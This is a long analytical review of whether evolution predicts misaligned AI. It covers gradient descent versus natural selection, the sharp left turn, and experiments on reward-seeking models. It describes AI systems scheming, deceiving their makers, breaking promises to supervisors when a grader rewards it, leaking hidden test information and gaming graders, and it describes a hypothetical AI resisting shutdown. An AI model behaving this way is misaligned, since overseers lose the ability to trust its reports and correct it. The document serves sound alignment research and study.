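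In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, object that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. They add that the misbehaviour it cites looks human, not alien. They have a point, since flattery and jealousy are poor evidence that training produces goals no human would recognize. Familiar motives could still be dangerous in a very powerful system, as human history shows.

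Alexander thinks the chapter on evolution is remarkably well done but puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. Bentham's Bulldog reaches a much lower figure by listing five ways humanity might escape extinction or permanent loss of control. Each estimate in the table is conditional on the other ways having failed.

| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
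| Current training methods turn out to be good enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8$, or about 2.6%. The individual numbers are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on alignment. If both 70% estimates dropped to zero and the others stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would be about 29%.

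The comparison with evolution is most relevant to whether current training methods are good enough, because selection on performance alone produced humans with goals other than fitness. It is much less informative about better methods. Nothing in natural selection inspected brains for unwanted goals or changed the environment to expose them, so its failure to make humans care about fitness can't show that developers who do these things will also fail.

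## How closely does gradient descent resemble natural selection?

Natural selection and gradient descent are closely related mathematically, although natural selection works on a population and gradient descent usually works on a single network. Critics of the evolution comparison can accept this, because most of their objections concern matters outside the equations, such as how little information a genome can hold or why human culture began to develop so quickly.

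### The same step

The likeness is easy to see in the one-parameter network from the beginning of this report. Its loss is $L = (2\theta - 6)^2$, which has a slope of $-16$ at $\theta = 1$. A step of gradient descent with $\eta = 0.0001$ therefore raises $\theta$ by 0.0016.

Suppose half of a population of these networks has $\theta = 0.99$, half has $\theta = 1.01$, and each network leaves copies in proportion to $e^{-L}$. The losses are 16.16 and 15.84, so the second type leaves about 1.38 times as many copies. Its share rises from 50% to 57.9%, and the average $\theta$ rises by 0.00159. Selection moved the average almost exactly as far as gradient descent did, without anyone calculating a slope. This is because the variance of $\theta$, which is 0.0001, plays the same role as the step size.

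Lande's equation, used to predict the cattle's horns and weight, is the general form of this. Its selection gradient is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness, so the equation describes gradient ascent, with the matrix of heritable variances and covariances in place of the learning rate $\eta$.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, extends the likeness to most learning algorithms. He splits any change in the average parameters into

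$$\Delta\bar{\boldsymbol\theta} = \mathbf M\mathbf f + \mathbf b + \boldsymbol\xi$$

The force $\mathbf f$ is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and the metric $\mathbf M$ rescales the step in each direction. The bias $\mathbf b$ covers changes that do not come from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol\xi$ is noise. The first two terms correspond to selection and transmission in the Price equation. In natural selection $\mathbf M$ is the covariance matrix of the traits, and in plain gradient descent it is just the step size. Adam, a popular training algorithm, estimates a separate scale for each parameter from its recent steps and adds momentum. As the spread of a population shrinks towards zero, the equation comes to describe a single network.

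Gradient descent also produces correlated responses. Suppose a network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. One of its behaviours has strength $a$ and another has strength $0.8a + 0.6b$. Training penalises only the first. Gradient descent lowers $a$ by, say, 0.5 and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the first behaviour falls by 0.5 and the second by 0.4. These are the same numbers as in the cattle example, but the behaviours are linked by a shared parameter instead of shared genes.

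Frank's equation classifies the parts of an algorithm, but it doesn't show that any population would evolve that way. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes this complaint, adding that Frank puts in the noise without deriving it from genetics. Grimmer divides a large asexual population into small lineages and follows the average of each. Mutation adds variance $\mu^2$ in every generation. Whatever part of it does not widen the spread within a lineage must appear as random differences between lineages, so to a first approximation the noise has the variance

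$$\mathbf W_g = \mu^2 \mathbf I - (\mathbf V_{g+1} - \mathbf V_g)$$

where $\mathbf V_g$ is the spread within a lineage in generation $g$. With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent, the common version that estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, is a faithful simulation of asexual evolution. Adam also needs a small change to its momentum.

The randomness of mutation therefore matters less than it seems to. Grimmer cites a 2021 result by Whitelam and colleagues that randomly changing a network's parameters, and mostly keeping the changes that help, approximates gradient descent with noise. Gradient descent avoids an enormous amount of trial and error by calculating the slope, but both methods change the parameters in the same direction on average.

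### What the equations leave open

Frank calls the law "not an empirical hypothesis", because it only divides a change into parts. It also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and Newton's method, a technique for finding the lowest or highest point of a function. Nobody expects Newton's method to develop goals of its own, so the law can't be what made humans indifferent to their gene frequencies.

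The equations describe how parameters change under a given criterion. The AI that sought doors and the AI that sought red things earned the same reward in every training maze, so selection in those mazes could not favor either. Which one training produces depends on the parameters' starting values and what they do inside the network. The equations therefore can't show whether training will produce the wrong goal.

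Grimmer's result also applies to asexual populations, but human ancestors reproduced sexually. More importantly, the "parameters" in evolution are genes, or traits that depend on genes, while in training they are the strengths of the network's connections.

### A recipe and a finished brain

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Listing their strengths at just one bit each would fill more than 16,000 genomes. The genome can therefore only contain a recipe for growing a brain that learns what the genome doesn't specify.

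Training sets the network's connections directly. A network with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, or about 270 genomes. (These are storage capacities. Much of the genome has no known function, and a trained network usually still works when engineers store it less precisely.)

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, therefore prefers a different comparison. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he matches the genome with the code that sets up training, and a person's lifetime of learning with training by gradient descent. Evolution then corresponds to researchers trying out different network designs and settings.

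Critics use the size of the genome to explain why evolution failed to make people care about fitness. Peralice doubts that any genome could make every adult, whatever their upbringing, want something as abstract as the spread of a particular molecule. If none could, evolution's failure is weak evidence about AI developers, who adjust the "brain" itself. An AI company would be in evolution's position if it tried to make a helpful AI by choosing only the network's design and training settings, which no company does.

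One of Quintin Pope's readers said that genomes plausibly do encode some high-level concepts, such as that of a snake. But gene frequencies have no recognizable look as snakes do, so peralice's point mostly holds. The more serious reply is that having room for a goal in a network doesn't help developers who don't know how to put it there. Gradient descent adjusts connections according to the outputs they produce, and nobody yet knows which settings would amount to a sincere wish to help. The small size of the genome removes one reason for expecting AI training to fail as evolution did, but the problem of the red doors still applies to a network of any size.

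Training also supplies far more feedback than natural selection does. If a person's number of surviving children is equally likely to be anything from zero to seven, that number provides three bits of information over a whole lifetime. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can provide almost 17 bits, and language models train on trillions of tokens. That much feedback should rule out many wrong ideas about how text works, but it rules out wrong goals only where they lead to different text.

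In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Pope (2023) argues that every brain learns afresh from its own experience, so an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are the products of two different training runs. On this view, people were not trained in the ancestral environment and then put to use in the modern one. A difference in behavior between the hunter and the office worker would be unsurprising, and it would not be an example of a trained system failing in new conditions.

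The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this less comforting than Pope did. He argued that if people's values depend so heavily on the details of what they learn from, the same may be true of AI systems, which companies keep retraining on new data with new methods. Pope answered that a system's values can only come from its training. Pope is right that learning makes the two cases different, but he overstates the difference. Babies like sweetness from birth, and the same liking helped their ancestors find ripe fruit. So at least some proxies were fixed before conditions changed.

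### A criterion that moves

Sotala's doubts about whether fitness was ever the target lead to another objection, which is that the traits natural selection favours keep changing, as they did for the peppered moths. In some conditions bacteria gain by making a toxin and its antidote, and in others they do better without either, because making them uses energy. But a language model learning to predict text has the same loss function throughout training.

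A reader replied that reinforcement learning is much less stable, citing AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. Early in training, a crude tactic might beat weak opponents and earn reward, but it loses once the opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is rewarded for winning throughout training, whereas the bacteria's situation is more like rewarding the program first for winning and later for losing. But whether a move is good depends on the opponent, much as whether a body works well depends on its surroundings.

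Another reader suggested describing the criterion as a rule. If a species moves from a cold place to a warm one, selection favours long fur and then short fur, but it favours the rule "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat" throughout. Some animals grow their coats by such a rule. Long and complicated rules are harder to maintain, because unused parts decay when nothing selects against mutations in them. Similarly, neural networks often get worse at an old task while training on a new one.

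The objection is therefore stronger against comparisons with text prediction than with reinforcement learning, where developers also replace the tasks and the scoring procedures as they go. Sotala still accepts part of the original lesson, that a goal formed in one setting may have quite different results in another. He objects to the stronger claim that an AI's behaviour will then become unrecognizable, pointing out that people still eat, make friends and raise children.

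However, old motives can produce very new behaviour. For almost all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a few decades, people organized a worldwide campaign and wiped out smallpox. Curiosity, compassion and fear of death, which people already had, were enough once they understood how the disease spread. An observer who had only watched their ancestors would have had trouble predicting this.

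MacAskill pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can look inside a network, test it and train it again. But tests show how an AI behaves at its present level of ability. The most alarming prediction drawn from human evolution is that an AI could pass every such test and then behave differently once it became more capable.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares named this change the sharp left turn. He expects that some AI will eventually become good at things far outside its training, including physics, bioengineering and psychology, and capable enough to threaten the whole world. It may not need specific training for its greatest feats, since humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares predicts that the AI's alignment will fail to keep up with its abilities, just as learning about genetics did not stop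 humans from inventing condoms.

To show how this could surprise people, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many video games, where the AI learns to follow goals described in English. The company teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for being switched off, and to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft. The AI also answers moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. The training that corrected its reasoning errors still works, but the training that made it accept being switched off does not, and it starts deceiving its makers when that is useful.

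Soares expects this asymmetry because he thinks good reasoning has a structure that an AI can learn from many different tasks. An AI that believes false things does worse at both chemistry and chess, so whatever it trains on pushes it towards the same habits of thought. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its makers' goals, because an excellent reasoner can pursue almost anything. A capable planner with nearly any goal can also see that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding.

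Byrnes sets out the opposing case, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If an AI acquires human preferences, those preferences can likewise cover actions nobody yet knows how to perform. This is a good answer to the idea that values must lag behind abilities, but it assumes that the AI has acquired the preferences rather than merely behaving as if it had, and Soares disputes that assumption.

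Soares doesn't count it as good news when AI systems answer moral questions well, because the systems in his story also answer them well. He admits that his view has the "inconvenient property" of leaving sceptics unconvinced until it is too late. Some things could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence. But this leaves anyone outside the argument relying heavily on the human example, which Pope thinks provides no evidence at all.

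### Why humans pulled ahead

Pope attributes the leap in human abilities to culture, which lets people pass on knowledge, whereas other animals' learning is almost entirely lost when they die. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes roughly one change to the species. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning, the total grows about 100,000 times as fast as it would through evolution alone.

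On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, and a huge stock of wasted learning suddenly became useful. AI developers have no comparable stock. They put most of their computing power into a few large training runs, and each new model learns from text that already contains what earlier generations discovered. Developers often train a new model from scratch, but this wastes little because each model uses so much more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used $0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + \dots$, or about 11% of the new model's total, so recovering all of it would hardly produce a leap.

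Pope lists what developers would have to do to repeat the human case:

1. Deliberately create a learning process inside the training process, with an internal measure of success that makes no mention of human values.
2. Give the inner process billions of times as much optimization power as the outer one.
3. Let it run without supervision or interference from the outer process.

He compares this to a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but the only lesson for other manufacturers is not to use landmines.

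Pope's list is a little out of date, because developers have since trained models to reason at great length before answering. One reader asked whether a very long chain of reasoning meets the list's conditions. Another answered that it differs from an animal's life in two ways. Training can change the network in response to the reasoning itself, whereas evolution has no access to what an animal experienced. The network also keeps whatever it learned about human values from text, rather than starting from nothing each time. Both differences are real, though the first helps only if developers use it.

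Mowshowitz objected that most of the list is unnecessary. He argued that an inner learning process would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident, and that it wouldn't need to be billions of times stronger than the process that made it. Pope replied that he was listing only what would reproduce the human leap for the same reasons, and that misalignment could still arise in other ways. That is a fair defence of the list, but it makes Pope's conclusion narrow, because the conclusion doesn't cover those other ways.

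They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz argued that if civilization had developed gently over millions of years, with people consciously maximizing their fitness, everyone would find this reassuring about AI. The actual history should therefore make people more worried. Pope's answer was that evolution would have produced the human leap whether or not intelligent systems have any general tendency to make such leaps. The disagreement comes down to one number in Bayes' rule:

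$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{human leap} \mid \text{general tendency})}{P(\text{human leap} \mid \text{no general tendency})}$$

Both sides put the top of the fraction near 1. If Pope is right, the bottom is also near 1 and the odds don't change. If Soares is right, the bottom is close to zero, and the human leap is very strong evidence. Someone who thinks Pope's explanation has an even chance of being right should use about 0.5 for the bottom. This would double their odds that there is a general tendency, raising a 20% probability, for example, to 33%. So Pope's account of the human leap removes the evidence entirely only if it is almost certainly right.

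### Was culture the missing piece?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone understands the leap so well. Animals passed on what they learned long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents, and in parts of the monkey cortex about 10% of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. If animals already had such a broad channel for learning from each other, it is odd that evolution had not widened it sooner, given how much there was to gain.

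Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution. Once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than people forgot them, they could vary and compete. This began a second search alongside the genetic one, which found fire, language and trade. To show how sudden this change might be, Kulveit imagines a world where reciting exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50%. Animals there could have had plenty of capacity to pass the spell on for a long time, but it would have made no difference until one of them found the spell by chance.

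A reader thought Kulveit was underrating speech. Imitation can copy how an animal does something but not why it works, and young beavers inherit a dam but no improvements in dam design. On this view, Pope went too far when he said that all of an animal's learning dies with it, but he could say instead that the learning never builds up from one generation to the next, and most of his argument would still hold.

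The archaeological record doesn't settle the matter. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing about 6,000. The long delay suggests that a bigger brain was not enough, which fits both Pope's and Kulveit's views. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, so it can't have depended on one lucky discovery. Kulveit's objection is a good reason to be less sure of Pope's explanation, but it doesn't show that AI will make a similar leap, and Kulveit is also sceptical of strong claims that it will.

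Byrnes thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture work. Progress requires people to produce and share ideas, judge which ones are good, and keep building on the good ones. Language models are excellent at sharing ideas. But a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell when an idea makes sense. Software can check a formal proof, but there is no equivalent for running a business or making policy. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI systems didn't yet have this full set of abilities to any significant degree, but he expected that future ones would.

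His own version of the evolution story replaces natural selection with a designer called Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted people to maximize their genetic fitness. Ev gave them a brain that learns, a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar, tested them in Africa and then left. Ev returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Human brains have hardly changed, but people have transformed their surroundings, and the drives Ev gave them now lead to things Ev never tested for.

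Ev is a better comparison than evolution because Ev, like a developer, has intentions and makes design choices. The strongest objection to the comparison is that AI companies don't have to go away for 100,000 years, as Ev did. Byrnes thinks supervising an AI while it works is much more valuable than testing it beforehand. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. An AI that keeps making discoveries would be similarly hard to predict from tests. Supervision could catch the changes as they happen, provided people can follow what the AI is doing.

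Byrnes thinks the turn will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste most of that time.

### When AI does the research

Pope never ruled out very fast progress, and he described two ways it could happen without repeating human evolution. AI systems could gather their own new training data, or they could contribute to AI research, in which case progress would accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. He thought neither would be as abrupt as the human leap and that researchers could study both in advance.

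The research route is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI tracks it in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models for users.

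These percentages cover only the tasks in each group, not all AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". If a project needs five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and each succeeds independently at these rates, an agent would have finished the project unaided 0.06% of the time in March and 2% of the time in October. At a success rate of 90% per task, it would finish 59% of the time, so steady improvement on short tasks can look sudden to someone waiting for complete projects.

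These points don't strengthen the argument from human evolution. People advanced for 100,000 years with much the same brains, whereas AI research changes the AI itself. Byrnes makes this distinction himself. He compares AI systems doing AI research to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants, which early humans didn't do. Soares also says that the sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to improve itself. So Pope could be right about why humans pulled ahead, and AI could still advance dangerously fast for another reason.

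For that case, Pope relies on a separate argument. He compared a list of alignment methods with a list of recent advances in AI, such as better ways of dividing computing power between model size and data, and expected no advance to conflict catastrophically with any method. He made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, and urged researchers to measure the conflicts instead of trusting his guess. If AI systems make the same kinds of advances as human researchers, only faster, his expectation is reasonable for each advance on its own. But a company that makes ten advances in the time one used to take has a tenth of the time to check each.

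In 2023, Mowshowitz asked why many copies of a human-level AI researcher, working at computer speed, wouldn't speed up progress by orders of magnitude. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules because of the dangers of this acceleration. The second of Pope's three conditions still looks remote, since no company gives an inner process billions of times the power of the outer one. The third, a process that runs without supervision, becomes easier to meet with every research task that agents complete on their own.

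## Do trained AI systems come to value what their training rewards?

Critics of the comparison with evolution can study trained AI systems directly instead. Researchers can save a model at several stages of training and give every version the same test, which nobody can do with human ancestors. Such experiments have found two kinds of failure, and human evolution is a good precedent for only one of them.

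An AI can pursue a proxy for reward, as people pursue sweetness. It can also pursue the reward itself, or the approval of whatever assigns the reward, instead of what its designers wanted. This would be like a person setting out to spread copies of their genes, which very few people do. Developers have to worry about both possibilities because a reward is only their attempt to measure what they want.

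### Running past the coin

In an early experiment, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They also mention a program for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital that took the image.

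The running agent is a real version of the AI that sought red things instead of doors, and it fits the human precedent well. It also establishes the weakest version of the argument from evolution without relying on biology. But the agent could hardly have learned to pursue reward itself, because a small network that plays one game has no concept of a reward function, whereas language models have read about them.

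*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example of what can follow. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but left stray data in view indicating that the grader, an automatic process that scores answers, rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often models behave this way.

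### Different motives, same score

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a "behavioural selection model" for predicting which motives training will produce. They treat motives much as biologists treat alleles. Each motive affects what the AI does, and training strengthens the motives that lead to rewarded actions.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a graph of causes and effects. For an AI that learns to write programs, a simplified version is:

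actions → tests passed and reviewer's score → reward → influence after release → long-term results

The reviewer is a second network that evaluates the program. "Influence" means how much a motive affects the AI's actions. One can predict a motive's influence after release by working out which actions the motive leads to and following the arrows to see how much those actions add to that influence.

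Suppose a program is scored on ten tests worth a point each, and a reviewer can add two more points. One test is faulty and can only be passed by giving a wrong answer. An AI that only wants to write correct programs will fail that test and get at most 11 points. The AIs in the table all get 12.

| What the AI wants | Why it gives the wrong answer | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| High reward (a fitness-seeker) | The answer earns a point | Keeps doing whatever it thinks training would reward |
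| Power in the long run (a schemer) | A high score protects its motives until release | Tries to gain power |
| Passing tests and pleasing reviewers (a bundle of proxies) | It wants every test to pass | Varies with the proxies, and may change little |

A fitness-seeker aims at influence after release, or at a close cause of it, such as reward. A schemer aims at something later in the causal chain, which it needs influence to achieve. The proxies come earlier in the chain. Training on the score alone doesn't favor any of these aims over the others, although it does select against the AI that wants correct programs.

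Motives related to reward do not always gain influence. For example, an AI might want a high number in the log file where the company records rewards. As long as it cannot edit the file, it has to write programs that score well to get that number. If it gains access, it can change the number without changing the reward that training uses, and acting on the motive no longer increases the motive's influence.

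In these terms, people are bundles of proxies, which is one of the possible outcomes in the model. Evolution produced that outcome, but this doesn't establish which one AI training will produce.

### What breaks the tie

A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of proxies, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers. The number of possible goals also favours schemers, since almost any long-term goal can be a reason to seek power, though this argument has the same weakness as other counting arguments. But a schemer also has to work out that reward serves its real goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this extra reasoning might disappear, since it never changes the score, and leave an AI that wants reward for its own sake.

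Bundles of proxies are fast, because habits suited to a particular task need no reasoning about reward. They can also be enough if a company uses only a few kinds of scoring. They work less well when the AI meets a new kind of task, where it has no habit to follow but can work out what will score well.

The outcome also depends heavily on the model a company starts with because, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, reward can act only on what the model tries. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect of the starting point. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without ever happening to try certain cheats that would have been rewarded. They therefore treat success in training as important but not decisive evidence about an AI's motives.

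Developers also test their models, which adds another round of selection. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers give an AI real control over its own reward in an isolated setting. An AI that cares only about its present reward should set it to the maximum, if it believes the offer. But a fitness-seeker that wants influence after release would decline, as would a schemer, because misbehaving might stop the company from releasing it. If developers keep retraining until the model passes, they may replace a motive they can detect with one they can't. Ofria's self-copying programs got past his speed test in much the same way.

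Redwood Research also describes a narrower fitness-seeker that cares only about the reward credited to its current action. It would be just as helpful in ordinary use as one that cares about the whole task, and it might be safer because taking over the world in a single action is nearly impossible.

In a later note, Mallen acknowledged that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which "might be the dominant cause" of its motives. The model also largely leaves out culture. Mallen thinks a huge part of human motivation comes from cultural evolution rather than selection in the ancestral environment, and expects the same of AI systems once they can stay coherent over long periods and share memories. The model therefore applies mostly to the near future, and while it is a reasonable guide to what a round of training strengthens, it is a poor guide to what an AI might conclude after months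 of thinking about its goals.

### Changing a model's mind about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

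They instead gave the models false beliefs through extra training on invented documents, such as news articles, company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. About 4,600 documents described each preference. The documents described what graders or other people wanted, but not AI models complying with those wishes, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

Teaching one belief at a time turned out to be misleading. In an early trial, they used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and taught it that European law required a certain style of programming. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. They solved this by setting two authorities against each other and training two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader $G$ prefers a style $f$ while another authority $D$, such as the users, prefers the alternative.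 The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the other authority, and zero if neither belief affects the model's behavior. To check the measure, the researchers trained one model to please the users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please.

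Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of o3 saved during one long run of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. They began with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and European law, so the models had not just become more obedient to everyone.

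Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version usually followed the grader, so it usually broke promises that it believed the leadership wanted it to keep, and usually kept them when it believed the leadership wanted the task finished.

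The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The larger effect was in the other direction, when a model that usually broke its promise came to believe that its grader valued honesty.

Training a model to cheat on its tests also made it follow the grader more closely. In a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on a question of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap changed far less in a similar model based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, which trained both models, had already judged the Kimi-based model to be the weaker cheater.

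This is better evidence than a collection of worrying transcripts, because the two copies of each model differed only in what the documents had taught them. But it covers only one training run, and versions of o3 without the safety training a company adds before release. The rise was also stronger on some tasks than on others. And the method cannot distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, since both follow the grader as long as doing so is useful.

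In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

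### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The variety of the training could be one reason why some runs produce reward-seeking and others do not. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI reasons about reward before acting, $s$ its average reward when it does, and $l$ its average reward when it relies on skills learned for that particular task. Its expected reward is

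$$p s + (1 - p)\, l$$

If $s$ is greater than $l$, training increases $p$. But practice also improves the local skills, and once $l$ catches up with $s$, training stops pushing $p$ up. The outcome depends on whether $s$ or $l$ improves faster, and on how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why variety in training tasks matters. Suppose an AI reasons about reward in 1% of sessions at first. Each practice session on a task raises the odds of this by 10%, until the local skills for that task work as well as reasoning about reward, which takes ten sessions. If the company runs 100 sessions on one task, only the first ten have any effect, and the share of sessions in which the AI reasons about reward rises to 2.6%. If the company instead runs ten sessions on each of ten tasks, and the habit of thinking about reward carries over between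 tasks while the local skills do not, all 100 sessions have an effect and the share rises to 99%.

*Physics of RL* likewise finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to take over. The paper treats the details of its model as provisional, since the model assumes, among other things, that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking. A reader raised the more basic objection that variety should favour anything that transfers well, including the general skills that developers want. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many tasks but isn't reward-seeking.

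In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and test it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could show whether variety has the same effect in real training as in the toy model.

If variety does favour reward-seeking, the standard way to stop an AI from learning a proxy could encourage it to seek reward instead. Developers vary the training, for instance by moving the coin around, so that running to the right no longer earns reward. But an AI that works out what each grader rewards will do well in all the new levels too.

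### Closer to the criterion than people are

The promise-breaking versions of o3 don't fit the usual lesson from human evolution. Most people roughly understand what natural selection favours but aren't interested in pursuing it. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour drastically depending on what it thought its grader favoured. In that respect it is more like the rare men who donate sperm as often as they can than like a couple using contraception.

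One possible explanation, from the behavioural selection model, is that selection can only spread a motive that some individuals already have. Early humans did not know about genes, so they could not want to spread them, but a language model can learn what a grader is before its reinforcement learning begins.

The evidence so far also fits a milder interpretation, in which a model values graders' approval as a proxy for reward. Such a model might like to do what graders seem to want without caring about the number that training uses to change its parameters, much as people like praise without caring what it did for their ancestors. Højmark's experiments measure how a model responds to its beliefs about graders, and this model would respond in the same way as one that values the reward itself. The two would behave differently from each other if they could seize control of the reward, or if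 they became sure that nobody would ever grade them again.

Behavior resembling an interest in grading has also appeared outside experiments designed to look for it. METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. A fitness-seeker might do this, but knowing how an unclear task will be scored could also help a model whose only goal is to complete it.

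Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence about models' internal activity from two Anthropic reports. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads this activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation connected with graders. When they suppressed its influence, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The second result is more informative because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour, but it does not show that the model valued reward for its own sake.

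### When training produces what developers wanted

Companies also use reinforcement learning to encourage good behaviour directly, and some of that behaviour has extended well beyond the training tasks. Developers therefore do not always end up with only proxies and reward-seekers.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), OpenAI trained models in realistic situations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. The models also improved on several other alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved on kinds of tasks they had left out of training and on separate alignment tests. It also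 became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to play a harmful character.

Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but the strongest independent support so far comes from a single small model.

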